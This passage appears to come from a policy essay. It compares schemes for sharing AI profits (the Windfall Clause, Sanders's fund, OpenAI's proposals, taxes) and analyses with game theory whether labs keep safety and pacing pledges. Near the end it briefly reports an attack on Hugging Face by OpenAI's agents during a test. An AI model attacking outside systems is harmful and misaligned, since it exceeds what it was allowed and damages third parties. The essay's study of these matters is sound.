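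They treat worldwide distribution as the sensible default and suggest letting people elect some of those who spend the money. The public would then have a say in how the gifts are spent, but not in which systems the lab builds.

### Sanders's sovereign wealth fund

A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that a government owns. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, would give such a fund half of every large AI company in the United States. Legally the transfer is a tax, but companies would pay it in newly issued shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the fund. It would lose no cash, but its existing shareholders would own half as much of the company.

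A company would have to issue shares of every class in proportion, so it couldn't give the public only non-voting shares. This matters at Anthropic, where the founders' majority comes from a single special share, according to Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut*.

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sen. Bernie Sanders' office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. Half of Anthropic and OpenAI would have been worth about $1.4 trillion in November, so most of the money would have to come from other companies. The bill also covers data centres, AI chips and advanced robots, and applies to any company whose yearly sales from these activities exceed $200 million. Large companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI businesses first.

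The fund could pay out 5 per cent of its value each year, which is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million Americans, but it is less clear where the cash would come from. Shares produce cash only if the company pays dividends or the owner sells them, and the two specialised labs have no profits to pay out. If the companies paid dividends worth 0.5 per cent of their value, the fund would receive $35 billion, or about $100 a person. To pay the fund $350 billion, the companies would also have to pay their other owners $350 billion. The total of $700 billion is close to the $828 billion that five of the largest companies expected to spend on equipment in 2026. The fund could sell shares instead, but each sale would reduce the public's ownership and votes.

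Sanders told AP that the public wouldn't lose money "even if there is a bust in the bubble" (*Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*, 2026). The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but if their value halved, the $1,030 payment would halve too, and people who had come to rely on it would lose income.

The tax is also less of a one-time event than Sanders suggests, because whenever a company issues more shares, it has to give the fund an equal number. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and the fund owns half. If the company sells $10 billion of new shares, it becomes worth $110 billion, and the fund's half is now worth $55 billion. The fund has gained $5 billion without investing anything, and the earlier private owners have lost $5 billion. This is a heavy charge on companies that depend on investors' money, as the labs do. OpenAI alone raised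 $122 billion in March 2026, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*.

The $200 million threshold creates a jump that the Windfall Clause avoids. A company with sales of $199 million would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe half its shares. A company couldn't avoid the threshold by splitting into smaller ones under the same control, because the bill adds their sales together. But a founder could limit the company's growth, sell it to a larger company, or start the business in another country.

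The public would get a strong say through a seven-member commission, which would cast the fund's votes and put its own representatives on company boards. These representatives would be allowed to put worker welfare, public safety and the environment ahead of profit. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block a decision that needs a majority of shareholders, but couldn't pass one without support from other shareholders.

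BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) shows that in August 2026 the bill was still in the Senate committee that received it on the day it was introduced. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes its passage as unlikely under Republican control of Congress. Any bill that hasn't passed when a Congress ends in January lapses, and its supporters have to reintroduce it.

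### Evidence from Alaska and Norway

Sanders cites two existing funds, both of which get their money from oil. Alaska's pays a yearly dividend to nearly everyone who has lived in the state for at least a year. His bill lists the recent payments:

| Year | Payment per person |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $3,284 |
| 2023 | $1,312 |
| 2024 | $1,702 |
| 2025 | $1,000 |

Bad investments don't fully explain the 60 per cent fall in one year. Alaska also uses the fund to run the state, so money spent on teachers and police isn't available for dividend cheques. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that the cut was legal. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026) adds that the fund performs well but costs much more to manage than a typical index fund.

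Alaska's dividend provides some reassurance about paying people without conditions. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with similar states and found that the dividend hadn't reduced employment overall, though more people worked part-time. But the dividend is usually only one or two thousand dollars a year, and people might respond differently to a payment they could live on.

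Norway puts its oil income into a fund instead of sending cheques to the public. Reason reports that politicians may spend no more than 3 per cent of the fund a year. The fund invests only abroad, in thousands of companies, and may not hold more than a tenth of the votes in any of them. Norwegians still argue about which companies are ethical enough to own. If a fund with such small stakes can't avoid political disputes, a fund that owned half of OpenAI couldn't either.

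Sanders's fund would be riskier than both. It would hold only AI companies, so the same crash might hurt both its value and people's jobs. Its 5 per cent payout would also depend on the shares' average value over a single year, whereas Alaska uses a five-year average. If the value fell from $7 trillion to $3.5 trillion and stayed there for a year, the payment would drop to about $515. With a five-year average, it would drop only to about $925 at first, giving families and Congress time to adjust.

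### What OpenAI proposes and what it has done

In April 2026, OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of ideas it calls "early and exploratory". One is a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. The fund would invest in AI companies and in other firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. Governments and AI companies would work out together how to provide the initial money. Gardels quotes the main passage on the fund in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*.

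Spreading the investments is an improvement on a fund that owns only AI shares, because citizens would gain even if a hospital chain or a carmaker ended up with most of the profit from AI. But the proposal leaves out how much OpenAI would pay, when and under what obligation, so a payment of either $1 billion or $1 trillion could satisfy it.

Gardels mentions a more specific proposal that Sam Altman made elsewhere, under which companies above a certain size would hand over shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value each year. At the November valuations, OpenAI would give about $31 billion in the first year and Anthropic $40 billion. If the fund kept all its shares, the other owners would hold 0.975ⁿ of the company after n years, so the fund would own about 22 per cent after ten years and half after about 27. Altman's plan would therefore give the fund the same stake as Sanders's, but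 a generation later, and investors would have time to see whether the companies could cope with the transfers.

OpenAI has also changed how it shares its own profits. It began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a company in 2019 to attract investors. The company capped investors' returns, with a limit of 100 times the original investment for those in the first round. Someone who invested $10 million in that round could get back up to $1 billion, and the nonprofit would receive the rest.

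In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the caps with ordinary shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26 per cent stake, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 per cent. The foundation will get more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

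As a simplified example of what the change did, suppose investors had put in $10 billion, all with returns capped at 100 times the investment, so they could receive up to $1 trillion.

| Total value of the company | Foundation's part with the cap | Foundation's part with 26 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | 0 | $130 billion |
| $1.25 trillion | $250 billion | $325 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4,000 billion | $1,300 billion |

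The foundation does better with shares as long as the company is worth less than about $1.35 trillion, and much worse if it becomes enormously valuable. The tenfold condition would return some of the difference, but only if the company is worth about $5 trillion or more. So OpenAI gave up some of the public's claim in the case the Windfall Clause was meant for, in return for a more certain share of moderate success. The foundation's 26 per cent stake also shrinks whenever the company issues shares to others.

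Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half the company. He reasoned that the nonprofit was giving up its claim to gains that could be worth trillions if advanced AI went well. OpenAI could answer that those trillions were unlikely to appear unless it could attract investors, who wanted ordinary shares. This answer has some force, but a buyer seeking a lower price would also give it.

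So far, little money has reached anyone. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), the foundation's shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave about $41 million in grants that year. A payout of 5 per cent of that value would have been more than $8 billion, though the comparison is a little unfair because the foundation had held the shares for only two months. Maginative's *OpenAI Completes Restructuring* reports that the foundation has set aside $25 billion for medical research and for protecting society against AI's dangers.

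The foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time, which is more control than Sanders's commission would have. But the public doesn't choose the foundation's directors. At the time of the restructuring, all but one of them also sat on the company's board, so overruling the board would have meant overruling themselves.

Anthropic's fund, with 5 per cent of the shares, has even less control. The founders have also promised 80 per cent of their shares to charity, but those pledges aren't legally binding, according to Free Press Journal's *Here's How Much Anthropic's Seven Co-Founders Could Each Be Worth*.

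### Taxing AI profits

A government could tax AI companies' profits and leave their ownership unchanged. Norway takes 78 per cent of oil profits (Huang and Manning, *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*), but companies still drill there because the state also bears most of the costs.

Suppose an oil company spends $100 million and gets back $130 million. If the state bears 78 per cent of the spending and takes 78 per cent of the proceeds, the company puts in $22 million and receives $28.6 million. It still earns 30 per cent on its money, so a project that was worth doing before the tax still is. Norway's system comes close to this. Such a tax takes most of the rent, which is economists' term for profit above what investors need to go ahead.

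For AI, the same method would be expensive at first. If the US government bore 78 per cent of OpenAI's $10.9 billion operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, taxpayers would pay the lab $8.5 billion for that quarter and would be funding a race they may want to slow down. The government could instead let the lab deduct past losses, with interest, from later profits. But then the public would wait a long time for revenue, because OpenAI expected to spend nearly $280 billion more than it would take in between 2026 and 2030, according to SmartAsset.

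A lab can put the legal ownership of a model in a subsidiary in a low-tax country, whereas an oil field can't leave Norway. To limit this, more than 130 governments agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15 per cent for large multinational companies, but the United States later obtained an exemption from the main rules for American groups.

A sales tax on AI services is harder to avoid because the customer's country collects it. A 10 per cent tax on a $240 yearly subscription raises $24 wherever the lab is based, so even a country that hosts no lab could use it. But a hospital or a student may pay the tax through a higher price, and a country with few subscribers would raise very little.

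### When AI could pay for a general dividend

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, published a model in 2025 of when profits from AI could pay everyone a basic income. He assumed that:

- production consists of many tasks that can't easily replace one another, and machines do some of them;
- no new jobs appear for people who lose theirs;
- the state receives 15 per cent of the profits from AI;
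- the basic income costs 11 per cent of national output, which in the United States would be roughly $10,000 a person.

Under these assumptions, AI would have to be roughly five to seven times as productive as existing automation. If the state received a third of the profits instead, about three times would be enough. Raising the share above half would lower the required productivity much less.

If the state takes a larger share of AI profits, it can raise the same amount from smaller profits. To collect 11 per cent of national output by taking 15 per cent of AI profits, the state would need those profits to equal 73 per cent of national output. If it took a third, they would have to equal 33 per cent, and if it took half, 22 per cent. AI profits are far below all three levels today, and Anthropic and OpenAI have no operating profit.

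Nayebi also found that competition delays the dividend by reducing the profits that fund it. But competition also benefits the public through lower prices, so this finding isn't a reason to welcome monopoly. When competition lowers the price of a chatbot from $20 to $5 a month, the state loses revenue but each subscriber saves $180 a year. A government that relied on AI profits to fund the basic income would have a reason to ignore that benefit and protect the labs from competition.

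The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood suggest relying on taxes on what people consume if AI replaces workers, because taxes on wages would then raise less. Later, AI systems might use up much of what the economy produces, for example by building more data centres. A tax on human consumption would not cover this, so the state would have to tax the AI systems directly. Taxing them more in the early years would slow their growth and leave less to tax later, so the best rate depends on how much people care about the future.

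A larger economy doesn't by itself make everyone better off. In 2017 Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued that, under plausible conditions, governments could compensate the people who would otherwise lose, using taxes that don't discourage production. But the form of the compensation matters. In an invented economy, ten workers earn 6 each and owners receive 40. AI then raises total output from 100 to 150, two workers lose their jobs, and the other eight still earn 6.

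| | Owners | Each employed worker | Each worker who lost a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 40 | 6 | 6 |
| With AI, no transfer | 102 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 to each worker who lost a job | 90 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 to all ten workers | 42 | 12 | 6 |

If payments go only to the two, they cost 12 per cent of the owners' income and leave nobody worse off than before. A general dividend that gave the two as much would cost 59 per cent. If a tax that high led the owners to build less, it might leave them, and perhaps everyone, worse off. A smaller dividend of 1.2 for each of the ten would cost the same as the targeted payments but leave the two with only a fifth of their old income.

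A general dividend is a poor way to compensate people for losing their jobs if only a few do, but it becomes more reasonable as more people lose theirs. It also saves officials from deciding who lost work because of AI, which would be hard to judge for a freelancer whose customers gradually stopped calling.

### Spreading ownership and access beforehand

Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, and Sam Manning think it is dangerous to wait until AI has made a few people rich and then tax them. By then those people might be powerful enough to avoid the tax, and workers who are no longer needed could not gain anything by threatening to strike. Huang and Manning therefore want predistribution, which means giving people skills, tools and property early enough for them to earn from AI themselves.

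Huang and Manning draw on Rawls's idea of a property-owning democracy, in which many people own productive property. Rawls preferred it to a welfare state that lets a few people own most of the wealth and then makes payments to the poor. Huang and Manning argue that the difference is also political, because governments listen to people whose taxes they need and may stop listening to people who only receive payments.

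Their proposals include training, reliable electricity and internet access, lower prices in poor countries, and a basic allowance of computing power for everyone. They also suggest that labs hand over shares in return for the public research they used, and that a trucking company that replaces its drivers with AI give those drivers some of its shares.

The best precedent for giving people capital is the GI Bill of 1944, which paid for American veterans' education and helped them buy houses and start businesses. It helped create a large middle class, although many colleges and banks kept Black veterans out. In the 1990s, Russia's government gave citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares in state companies, but many sold them cheaply because they needed cash, and a few very rich men ended up with much of the country's industry. Barring people from selling their shares for some years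 would reduce this danger.

Huang and Manning's argument is stronger for property than for skills. If AI became better than people at almost every job, a course in using AI tools would lose its value just when its graduates needed it, while a share in a data centre would become more valuable. Training is still sensible if many jobs remain for people, but a government unsure which will happen shouldn't rely on training alone.

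In 2025, Nick Bostrom proposed another way to spread ownership, which he calls open global investment. Companies would develop advanced AI and let people anywhere buy their shares. Governments would regulate the companies and agree not to seize them. Bostrom regards the model as imperfect but more practical than a single international project, because stock markets and company law already exist. Foreign investors who owned part of the leading company would also have less reason to fear it.

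However, letting people buy shares doesn't give them much. In the country of 50 million people with an average income of $1,500, the government would pay $1.6 billion, or about 2 per cent of national income, for 0.1 per cent of Anthropic at the November valuation. The price already includes the profits that investors expect, so the country would gain only if Anthropic did better than most investors expected. Menlo and Lightspeed, which bought early, have already received much of the reward.

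Another objection is that the model rewards the people who raised the risk. Suppose one investor pays for a lab to skip safety tests and get ahead, while another backs a careful lab that falls behind. If no disaster happens, the first investor gets rich. The girl in Azerbaijan, who faced the same danger, gets nothing unless somebody buys shares for her. The promise not to seize companies would also rule out anything like Sanders's transfer, however unfair the owners' gains turned out to be.

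Bostrom's supporters can answer that investors won't pay for something a government may take, and that states excluded from ownership have more reason to race or steal the technology. Both points support protecting property under known rules, but not exempting it from every later tax. A government could announce a charge for dangerous projects in advance and use the money to buy shares for people who can't afford them. This would answer much of the objection and keep ownership open.

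### Political control, conflicts of interest and lost innovation

Critics of public ownership worry about who would control it. Reason points to Russia, where President Putin has used the national fund to pay for the war in Ukraine. It says such abuse is unlikely in the United States, but that hundreds of billions of dollars could tempt officials. Sanders's bill offers some protection by limiting any party to four of the seven commissioners, barring commissioners from owning shares in the companies, and requiring them to publish their votes. The president could dismiss them only for failing in their duties. But in 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of several independent agencies with similar protection while their lawsuits continued, so a future president might well control the commission.

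A president who did so would have influence over half the votes at every major lab. For people who fear concentrated power, that could be worse than today, when the labs at least compete with one another. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors' conduct. This ban protects customers from higher prices, but a court might read it as stopping the commission from making all the labs delay a dangerous release together.

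Ownership also gives the government a reason to regulate AI companies leniently. If a safety rule reduced the value of the AI companies by a tenth, the $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion, and each American's payment would fall by about $100 a year. Some voters would blame the rule. A fund that owned a little of the whole economy, like the one OpenAI describes, would give the government a better incentive, because an AI accident that shut down banks and hospitals would reduce the fund's value too.

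Companies that propose these schemes have conflicts of interest. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reports that critics see OpenAI's ideas as a cover for avoiding regulation. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admits in its paper that the gains could end up with a few firms like itself. It is also funding 14 independent projects to test and challenge its ideas (OpenAI, *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026). OpenAI would show its sincerity better by naming a percentage and a date, and by accepting safety rules without making the fund a substitute for them.

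American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* argues that putting the government in the boardroom would slow innovation and deprive customers of new products. Analysts quoted by The Center Square expect companies to move abroad. The strength of these objections depends on the design. Taking half of existing shares can't discourage investments already made, although it may make investors fear that Congress will do it again. Taking half of every new share issue would discourage investment, as would a threshold low enough to include a start-up with $200 million in sales.

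Slower innovation isn't always a loss, since some of the research it delays may be dangerous. But a levy on shares is a poor way to slow dangerous research, because it slows work on a cancer detector as much as work on an agent that can hack into hospitals.

Much of the trouble comes from using one instrument both to share the gains and to control safety. Shareholders rarely vote on whether to release a model, so even a large block of shares gives the public only indirect control over safety, whereas a regulator can stop a release without owning any shares. A government could therefore give the regulator the power over safety and collect the money separately, through a modest yearly transfer of shares and a tax on rents once there are profits. A diversified fund could hold the shares and pay people according to a fixed rule. This would raise less in the first year than Sanders hopes for,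 but it would give investors fewer reasons to leave and put fewer companies under politicians' control.

### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who receives | When payment starts | Can a company avoid it? | Effect on investment | A say for the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | In principle, everyone in the world | Above 0.1% of world output, with large sums only above 1% | Yes, by not signing | Very small for now; stops some projects after a windfall | Perhaps over the gifts, none over the lab |
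| Sanders's fund | Americans | Shares at once, cash when companies pay dividends or the fund sells | By staying small or leaving the country | Makes it much more expensive to raise money | Half the votes, through a commission |
| OpenAI's proposed public wealth fund | Every citizen | No date | Depends on how governments fund it | Depends on how governments fund it | None in the main proposal |
| OpenAI Foundation | Causes its directors choose | Has started, with small grants | New share issues shrink its percentage | Small, since investors accepted the terms | None, though the foundation appoints the company's board |
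| Tax on AI profits | Whoever the legislature chooses | When the labs make profits | Partly, by moving profits abroad | Small if the state shares the costs | Only through elections |
| Predistribution | People who get training, tools or shares | Before AI replaces their work | Depends on who pays | May increase it, since more people can start businesses | Some, if the shares carry votes |
| Open global investment | Anyone who can afford shares | When shares rise or pay dividends | Yes, by staying private | Encourages it | Votes for shareholders, unless founders keep control |

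## Getting AI labs to keep a fair agreement

The Windfall Clause is voluntary, and a lab that signs it might still not pay. Suppose five labs promise to test every new system for six months and to give a tenth of their profits to a public fund. Each wants the other four to keep both promises, but might earn more by releasing its own system after two months and moving its profits into a subsidiary. The agreement will last only if each lab benefits from keeping it or somebody can punish a lab that breaks it.

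### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Take two labs that have promised to test. The table gives a lab's score in two versions of the situation.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs test | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Both release at once | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| This lab releases while its rival tests | 1 | 1/2 |
| This lab tests while its rival releases | 0 | 0 |

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two suspects, each of whom gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other. In the earlier example of two labs, each lab likewise gets more by releasing, whatever its rival does, so both release and each gets 1/3.

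In the assurance game, a lab does best by testing if its rival tests too. Releasing early brings only 1/2, perhaps because an untested system could damage the lab itself. But a lab that expects its rival to release should also release. If x is the chance that the rival tests, testing is better when

2/3 × x > 1/2 × x + 1/3 × (1 − x),

which means that x has to be more than 2/3. If the lab needs four rivals to test, and they decide independently, it has to be slightly more than 90 per cent sure of each one, because 0.9⁴ is only about 0.66.

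Good evidence that the other labs are testing is enough to keep an assurance game stable, but it doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, because a lab gains most from cheating when its rival is sure to keep the agreement. An executive who says "we would slow down if the others did" is claiming that the lab is in an assurance game. One could check this by asking what the lab would do if it knew its rivals had stopped.

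### Constrained maximisation

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier argues that people can escape the prisoner's dilemma without Hobbes's ruler if they are disposed to cooperate. He contrasts straightforward maximisers, who always do whatever will bring them the most, with constrained maximisers, who keep to a fair agreement even when they could gain by breaking it. A constrained maximiser does this only if she expects enough others to keep the agreement for her to do better than if nobody did. She stops cooperating when she expects others to exploit her.

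Constrained maximisers can do better because they cooperate with each other, but they have to recognise each other first. Suppose people meet in pairs and face the prisoner's dilemma in the table. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let p be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a straightforward maximiser who meets one of them exploits her. In all other cases both people defect and get 1/3. The expected scores are:

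- Constrained maximiser: 1/3 + r × p × 1/3 − (1 − r) × q × 1/3
- Straightforward maximiser: 1/3 + r × q × 2/3

Cooperation adds 1/3 to what a constrained maximiser would otherwise get, and being exploited costs her 1/3. A successful exploiter gains 2/3. The constrained maximiser therefore does better when

p/q > (r + 1)/r.

| Share of constrained maximisers (r) | p/q has to exceed |
|---|---|
| 1/10 | 11 |
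| 1/4 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 3 |
| 3/4 | about 2.3 |
| Nearly everyone | about 2 |

If half the population are constrained maximisers, with p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, then p/q is 4 and they average about 0.43, against 0.40 for the exploiters. If q rises to 0.3, p/q falls to about 2.7 and the exploiters do better. Cooperation is hard to start among people who mostly cheat, because the few cooperators rarely meet each other.

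### What inspections change, and what a small number of labs changes

Inspections can raise p and lower q. If labs judge each other from press releases, p might be 0.6 and q 0.3. Then p/q is 2, and cooperation isn't worthwhile even if half the labs are constrained maximisers. If inspectors raised p to 0.9 and cut q to 0.1, p/q would be 9, and cooperation would be worthwhile as long as more than an eighth of the labs were constrained maximisers.

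This works only if the other labs learn what the inspectors find in time to respond. A report published three months after a lab breaks its promise does little to lower q. Inspecting only one lab may even raise q, because a cheat can exploit a cooperator if he can recognize her as a cooperator but she can't recognize him as a cheat. A lab is in her position when it is inspected and its rivals are not, so an honest lab has a good reason to want its rivals inspected too.

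Gauthier's formula assumes many people who meet at random. With only five labs, each lab changes r by a fifth when it changes its own policy, and one cheat can exploit the other four at once. But the labs know each other and deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose two labs in the prisoner's dilemma agree to return to racing permanently after any breach. A lab that cheats gets 1 once and then 1/3 in every later round, while a lab that keeps its word gets 2/3 in every round. A lab does at least as well by keeping its word if the chance of another round is at least one half.

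That is encouraging for ordinary product releases, since another will nearly always follow. But a lab may have less reason to keep the agreement if it believes its next system will decide the race, because nobody could punish it afterwards.

### Objections to Gauthier's answer

Many philosophers doubt that a good reason to acquire a disposition is also a good reason to act on it. Gregory Kavka imagined a billionaire who will pay you $1 million if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You receive the money before the time comes to drink, so drinking the toxin then seems pointless. Gauthier answered that a rational person carries out a plan if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never adopted it. Critics reply that she would be even better off if she took the money and didn't drink. A lab that has gained its rivals' trust by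 promising to test its system is in much the same position once the system is ready.

A lab might also do best by only appearing to be a constrained maximiser. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their character fairly well but not perfectly. Staff who talk to reporters can make a lab's character easier to judge, but lawyers and press officers can make it harder. A lab's character can also change quickly. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days with a mostly new board. Anyone relying on the company to keep an agreement that week would have had to guess who would be running it.

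Another philosopher, Peter Danielson, argued that an even more profitable strategy is to cooperate only with those who would otherwise retaliate and to exploit anyone who cooperates unconditionally. If he is right, a lab that promises to hold back no matter what its rivals do invites them to exploit it.

Finally, Gauthier's constrained maximisers only have to keep agreements that are reasonably fair, so a lab that dislikes its share has an excuse to leave. Given these objections, a designer shouldn't rely on a lab's character when it is possible to inspect the lab and penalise cheating, even though labs may keep some promises without this.

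### Why labs might race towards a catastrophe

A large enough danger might stop the race by itself. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, researchers at the RAND Corporation, modelled a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. They found that if the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of being first, the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which mutual restraint is stable.

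The finance researcher David Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this no longer works once the race is under way. In his model, two players are each able to release AGI, and the game ends when one of them does. With probability π the system is safe and worth V. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player D, including the one that held back. The leader pays a cost I to release, and the follower gets a share S of the value. The two payoffs are:

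- Leader: (1 − S) × πV − (1 − π) × D − I
- Follower: S × πV − (1 − π) × D

In an invented example, V is 1,000, D is 5,000 and I is 100, all in billions of dollars. The system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and the winner takes everything, so S is 0. The leader expects 800 − 1,000 − 100 = −300, and the follower expects −1,000. Each player would rather lead than follow, even though leading brings an expected loss.

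The expected loss from a catastrophe is 1,000 in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a player compares them. A player prefers to lead whenever V exceeds I/π, which is 125 here, whether the loss if a catastrophe happens (D) is 5,000 or 50,000. But with D at 5,000, releasing the system makes a profit on average only if V exceeds 1,375. Tan calls the range between these two limits the "suicide region". If D doubles to 10,000, the upper limit rises to 2,625 while the lower one stays at 125, so a larger potential loss widens the range.

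Labs that trust themselves more than their rivals have an extra reason to hurry. If a lab thinks its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe but its rival's has only a 70 per cent chance, its expected loss from following rises from 1,000 to 1,500. Each lab may think its own system is the safer one.

Splitting the prize weakens the incentive to be first. If the follower gets half, leading brings no extra reward and still costs I, so neither player wants to go first. In the example, this happens once the follower's share reaches 43.75 per cent, and both players then have an expected payoff of −650. A share of 10 per cent raises the lower limit only from 125 to about 156.

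Tan suggests the Windfall Clause as a way to split the prize, but it fits his model poorly. The clause gives the money to the public, so it makes winning slightly less attractive but doesn't pay the rival to wait. To stop a race this way, labs would have to promise each other large shares of their profits. Competition authorities might well forbid that, and outsiders would have good reason to resent it.

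His other remedy is a deposit that a lab loses if it releases a system without an independent safety certificate. In his equations, the lab loses the deposit only if the system turns out to be unsafe, so preventing the release in the example requires a deposit of more than 3,500. But in his description of the scheme, the lab loses it as soon as it releases without a certificate. With that certain loss, a deposit of just over 700 is enough, because the leader's expected payoff from releasing falls below −1,000. The smaller deposit is much more practical, as long as whoever holds it can withstand pressure from a lab that has just won the race.

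The model depends heavily on what happens if a player waits. Tan assumes that the rival will then release an equally dangerous system, so waiting doesn't make anyone safer. If both players could wait, each would compare −300 with 0 and the size of the catastrophe would matter again. The agreement would also have a good chance of lasting, since a lab that broke it would be worse off. Verification is therefore most useful early, when it can show each player that the other isn't close to releasing. Tan warns that verification may have the opposite effect near the end, when it shows a player that its rival is about to win.

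The assumption that the winner takes everything is also uncertain. Rivals have often matched a leading model within months, which suggests that coming second still has value. But if lab leaders and governments expect the first AGI to bring lasting control over everyone else, they may race even if they are wrong.

### Promises to stop

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI left the details to individual agreements, but gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical condition.

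OpenAI's charter promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a value-aligned and safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. This would help the leader slow down, since it would have one fewer rival to fear. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is value-aligned, and it has continued to compete with Anthropic and Google. An outsider can't tell whether it has broken the promise or has concluded that no rival qualifies.

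In a policy published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, regardless of what other labs did. Version 3 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Gauthier would have some sympathy with this, since a lab that pauses alone gets a payoff of 0 in the prisoner's dilemma. But a constrained maximiser holds back if the others do, whereas the reported condition depends on Anthropic's lead, so two level labs could both cite it as a reason to continue. Anthropic also changed the promise by itself, which taught its rivals and the public that such a commitment lasts only until the lab revises it.

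### The pacing proposals

In September 2026 Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that labs should slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. Amodei runs Anthropic. One of his reasons was that AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, and the other was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. His essay links its aim to the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, but sharing a slogan doesn't commit a lab to anything. The commitments are in his three steps:

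1. Each lab gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of its own employees, so that they can check whether it follows its safety practices.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, without waiting for anyone else. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman agreed with the need to pace the frontier and said OpenAI would also adopt evaluators with employee-level access. Musk wrote "Dario is right", which isn't a promise. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow but companies could hold back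 new capabilities from the public. Holding them back would leave much of the danger in place, since the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test.

Amodei's step on evaluators is a sensible start. Anthropic loses little if its rivals refuse, and the step produces information that a later agreement on speed would need. But neither his pledge nor Altman's requires a lab to develop anything more slowly. Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that he also wants restrictions on chips for China to stay in place. Those restrictions may be wise for other reasons, but an offer to slow down only while staying ahead gives a rival little reason to slow down too.

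### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done since

Anthropic has partly kept its pledge. On 15 October it announced that six people from METR had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

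The rules on publication matter most, because other labs can't respond to findings they never see. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes terms under which Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what it removed.

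METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic has two lower levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest, including SecureBio, which works on biological risks, need its approval before they publish. CNA also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic later became more open in the talks. Altman's pledge reportedly had no date or publication terms, which makes it harder to hold OpenAI to it.

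Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. But those examiners work for the regulator, which can order a bank to change its practices. Anthropic chose METR, can end the arrangement, and doesn't have to follow its advice. METR's freedom to criticise is still valuable, since a lab that dismissed its evaluators after a bad report would draw more attention to the report.

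In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further and outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without people, and measures to pace the frontier. Amodei said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. He still thinks a full stop is neither possible nor desirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic itself would decide whether that condition is met, as OpenAI does under its charter.

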